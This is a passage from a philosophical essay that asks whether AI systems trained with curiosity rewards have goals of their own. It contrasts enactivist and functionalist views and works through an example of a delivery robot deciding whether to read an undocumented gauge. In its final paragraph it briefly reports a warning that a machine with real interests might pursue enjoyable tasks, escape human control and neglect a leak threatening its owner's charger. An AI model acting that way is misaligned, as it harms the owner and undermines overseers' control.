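The comparison does show that a motive can serve a further purpose without the animal having that purpose. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a philosophical paper, uses hunger as an example. The function of hunger is to make animals take in nutrients, but a hungry animal need not have any idea of nutrients and may just want to eat the thing in front of it. Likewise, the function of curiosity is to produce knowledge, but a curious animal need not be able to think about knowing. Pigeons will give something up to find out whether food is coming, even though they can't do anything about it.

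Someone who asks why a creature does something may want the history of the behavior or the creature's own reason for it. "Because curiosity helped its ancestors" is a good historical explanation of why a pigeon explores, but it doesn't replace whatever the pigeon wants. The interrogation of The Painting Fool switches between these two questions. "My programmer told me to" explains how the program came to read newspapers, but doesn't rule out the program also having its own reason.

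Breeders wanted dogs that herd and selected them for it, but few people would say that a sheepdog's eagerness to herd belongs to the breeder. This is a difficulty for a critic who might object that a machine's internal reward serves its engineer's goal, whereas an animal's drives come from evolution, which has no purposes.

So an outside origin doesn't rule out ownership, even when a designer had a purpose. But this gives no reason to think that a machine owns its reward. In the box world, the software labels an agent hungry at every step except the one after a meal, and an agent that never eats lives exactly as long as the best-fed one. The experiment shows how selection could produce a reward for opening boxes, but the comparison with evolution can't show whether opening a box matters to the agent.

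### Organisation instead of origin

Enactivists can accept all of this because their test doesn't depend on a system's history. Guckelsberger and colleagues apply Froese and Ziemke's two requirements that a system generate its own identity and regulate itself to stay within the conditions it can survive. They cite the philosopher Pim Haselager, who argues that only a system with a self-generated identity can "genuinely own and enact" its goals.

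On this account, a living bacterium that a chemist assembled molecule by molecule would have goals of its own, even though the chemist had designed every part. It would swim towards sugar because it would otherwise fall apart, and that explanation is complete without reference to anyone else's goal. A curiosity program that would continue to exist without doing anything would have no goals of its own, even if it had evolved over a billion generations.

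This answer gives a reason, other than our familiarity with dogs, for treating the sheepdog and The Painting Fool differently. It also explains why calling a reward intrinsic isn't enough. Singh and colleagues note that all of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, come from inside its body. We therefore can't use the location of the calculation to distinguish a system's own concern from one that somebody gave it.

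One objection is that self-maintenance seems too common. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but nobody supposes that a flame minds going out. An enactivist can answer that a flame doesn't detect that it is failing or adjust in response. This excludes the flame but doesn't explain why detecting and adjusting should make survival matter to a system. Guckelsberger and colleagues share Froese and Ziemke's caution that the two requirements may be necessary but not sufficient.

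A more serious objection is that people care about many things that do nothing for their survival. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. Guckelsberger and colleagues doubt that the Curious Whispers robots' taste in tunes is their own, because its connection with survival is unclear, but the same reasoning would also cast doubt on whether a person's taste in music is their own.

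They could reply that a person is a living thing whose other concerns grow out of the need to stay alive. They do suggest that a system that keeps moving away from danger, instead of just avoiding death, might develop more complex forms of creativity. But they leave the question of how to get from a minimal living system to a human artist for future research. Kiverstein and colleagues' self-sustaining habits could also account for such concerns.

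Even if the enactivists are right about caring, their argument gives little support to the claim about choosing. Guckelsberger and colleagues' account of value covers only what is useful to the system itself. On that account, a living robot would have a reason to deal with the leak, but it would have a reason to study one undocumented device before another only if one of them affected its survival. The researchers also warn that people may fail to recognise value in the behaviour of a system whose body and needs are very different from their own. Such a system could make choices that meet its own standard but are poor by ours.

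### Valuing information only as a means

Functionalists about choice deny that a machine needs to care about anything to choose well. One argument is that curiosity is only one way to get the benefits of investigation. A machine could look into a surprise because unexplained surprises tend to interfere with its plans, and stop once further answers would make no difference.

Suppose the overnight robot has 100 parcels to deliver in the morning, and there is a 30% chance that the leak will reach the charging point and leave the robot without power. It could guard the charger all night, but this would use enough charge to deliver 40 parcels. Suppose also that the robot knows the device is a gauge that will show whether the leak will spread, and that reading it uses enough charge to deliver 5.

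| Plan | Parcels delivered if the leak would spread (30%) | Parcels delivered if it would not (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Guard the charger | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Read the device, then decide | 55 | 95 | 83 |

Reading the device is the best plan by 13 parcels, even though the calculation gives no value to knowledge itself. Once the robot has the answer, it has no reason to read the device again. It also has no reason to watch the static or rearrange the cups, since neither would change how many parcels it delivers. This is a considerable advantage over the curiosity rewards, since either the static or the cups were a problem for nearly all of them.

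Some animal curiosity may also make up for limits that machines don't share. A kitten has to learn to pounce through play because no adult cat can copy its skill into the kitten's brain, whereas a company can copy a trained network into every robot it builds. A fleet of robots could explore without any of them being curious if each kept testing a different idea and sent its results to the others.

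But the robot could fill in the table only because it already knew what the device measured. With an undocumented device, it wouldn't know which decisions the reading might affect. Expecting knowledge to be usually useful has the same weakness as a language model's advice to investigate, because both favour every unfamiliar device equally.

The agents in the box world were in a similar position, because they used a simple learning method and couldn't know that food would arrive halfway through their lives. A planner that knew this could have practised opening boxes purely as preparation. These agents practised because of a built-in reward. Treating information as an end can therefore be a practical substitute for a calculation the agent can't make. A system might also need such rewards during training to become a planner good enough to do without them.

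In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, agents rewarded for a mixture of novelty and information were close to the best at finding rewards they did not know about beforehand. Nothing could harm these agents, so their success counts against the claim that good exploration needs stakes. But the environments were small, and the researchers had decided what was worth finding.

### Why means need an end

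A critic can reply that information has value as a means only if it serves some end. If the robot has no parcels to deliver, every figure in the table becomes zero and the robot has no reason to read the device. Giving it another goal that is itself a means only postpones the problem. Enactivists add that a living thing's reasons end in something of its own, its continued existence.

The critic is right that the calculation needs some final target, but this doesn't show that the system needs stakes, because the target can belong to someone else. A robot pursuing a company's goal of delivering parcels could choose sensibly without the parcels mattering to it. OMNI's agents learned a wide range of tasks using standards borrowed from people, after the researchers had removed hunger and enemies from the game.

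The reply is less satisfying in an unexplored area, where nobody may have a suitable goal to give the robot. A designer could make curiosity itself the final goal, as Moreno-Bote and colleagues do with variety. The robot could then rank the devices, but it is unclear what would make its ranking good. Gruaz and colleagues had to choose their own measures, and they found that the best curiosity reward depended on whether they measured places discovered, the accuracy of the agent's model or the evenness of visits.

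Saying that a robot chooses well means judging it by some standard, and people usually adopt such standards because they have something to gain or lose. So someone may need to have stakes even if the robot doesn't. The leak deserves attention because it would ruin the owner's charger, whether or not the robot would lose anything. Some philosophers think knowledge is worth having even if it benefits no one. If they are right, even the owner's stakes might be unnecessary for judging which device the robot should study.

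Natural selection produces good designs without wanting anything, but it works through the survival and reproduction of organisms, many of which plausibly do have something at stake. It might never have produced eyes or curiosity if nothing had depended on whether those organisms lived.

### Rewarded exploration and real interest

Any two situations resemble each other in countless ways, so an agent applying what it has learned has to work out which resemblances matter. Drawing on Dreyfus, Rafiee and Sutton suggest that the agent's goals and needs narrow these down. This is a reason to think that having needs helps an agent choose, but a goal supplied by an engineer might help in the same way.

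Rafiee and Sutton see both intrinsic rewards and methods that let an agent construct goals from its experience as moves towards evaluation centred on the agent. For example, a robot that tried to push a cup to the end of a shelf but left it in the middle could treat the middle as its goal and learn from the attempt. Its standards of success are then less fixed in advance. But Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense, in which standards arise from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized".

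Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They distinguish functionalist creativity, which depends on the qualities of the product, from ontological creativity, which also depends on the process and on who or what is creating. They think agents built on language models have some functionalist creativity but still lack important parts of ontological creativity. In their view, intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but being creative also requires sentience, at least on stricter philosophical definitions.

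They describe the intrinsic motivation used in reinforcement learning as an "approximate, synthetic version" of the real thing. It gives an agent an extra incentive to find solutions with useful features, such as covering unexplored ground. Real interest means finding the task enjoyable in itself, or reshaping it until it is. They also argue that an agent's experiences make no lasting change to the underlying model, and that the agent can't refuse to respond.

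The two papers disagree about whether language models can evaluate their own work. Rafiee and Sutton say the models depend on external signals for this. Franceschelli and Musolesi reply in effect that the agents built around them can now check a draft, gather more evidence and decide when to return an answer. Franceschelli and Musolesi seem right that these agents can evaluate their work, since an agent that tests and corrects its own code is plainly evaluating something. But the user can still set the standard the code has to meet, so Rafiee and Sutton's point about the source of the criteria still stands.

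Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute the missing motivation to a lack of consciousness and self-awareness, and the enactivists to a lack of precariousness. These explanations could give opposite results for the same system. A bacterium meets the enactivists' requirements but may well have no experiences. A conscious program running on a reliable server might enjoy a problem without needing to maintain itself. If such a program is possible, things could matter to a system whose existence is never at risk, although its stake would be its enjoyment or suffering rather than its survival.

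*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* makes rewarded exploration and real interest look less different. It describes curiosity in animals as a signal of ignorance that makes investigating attractive and learning rewarding. Animals don't need to form a question or understand that they lack knowledge to be curious. In outline, this is close to what an engineer builds with a prediction-error reward. A critic who says the attraction is a feeling in the animal but only a number in the machine would have to base that difference on something other than the structure the theory describes.

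Real interest might still improve a system's choices. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite research in which people's interest in a task made their solutions more creative, perhaps because they persisted longer or felt free to change the problem. A machine might do both without being interested. Franceschelli and Musolesi also warn that a machine with real interests might prefer enjoyable but useless tasks and escape human control. If the overnight robot came to love arranging cups, it would have a concern of its own, but it might ignore the leak until the charger failed.
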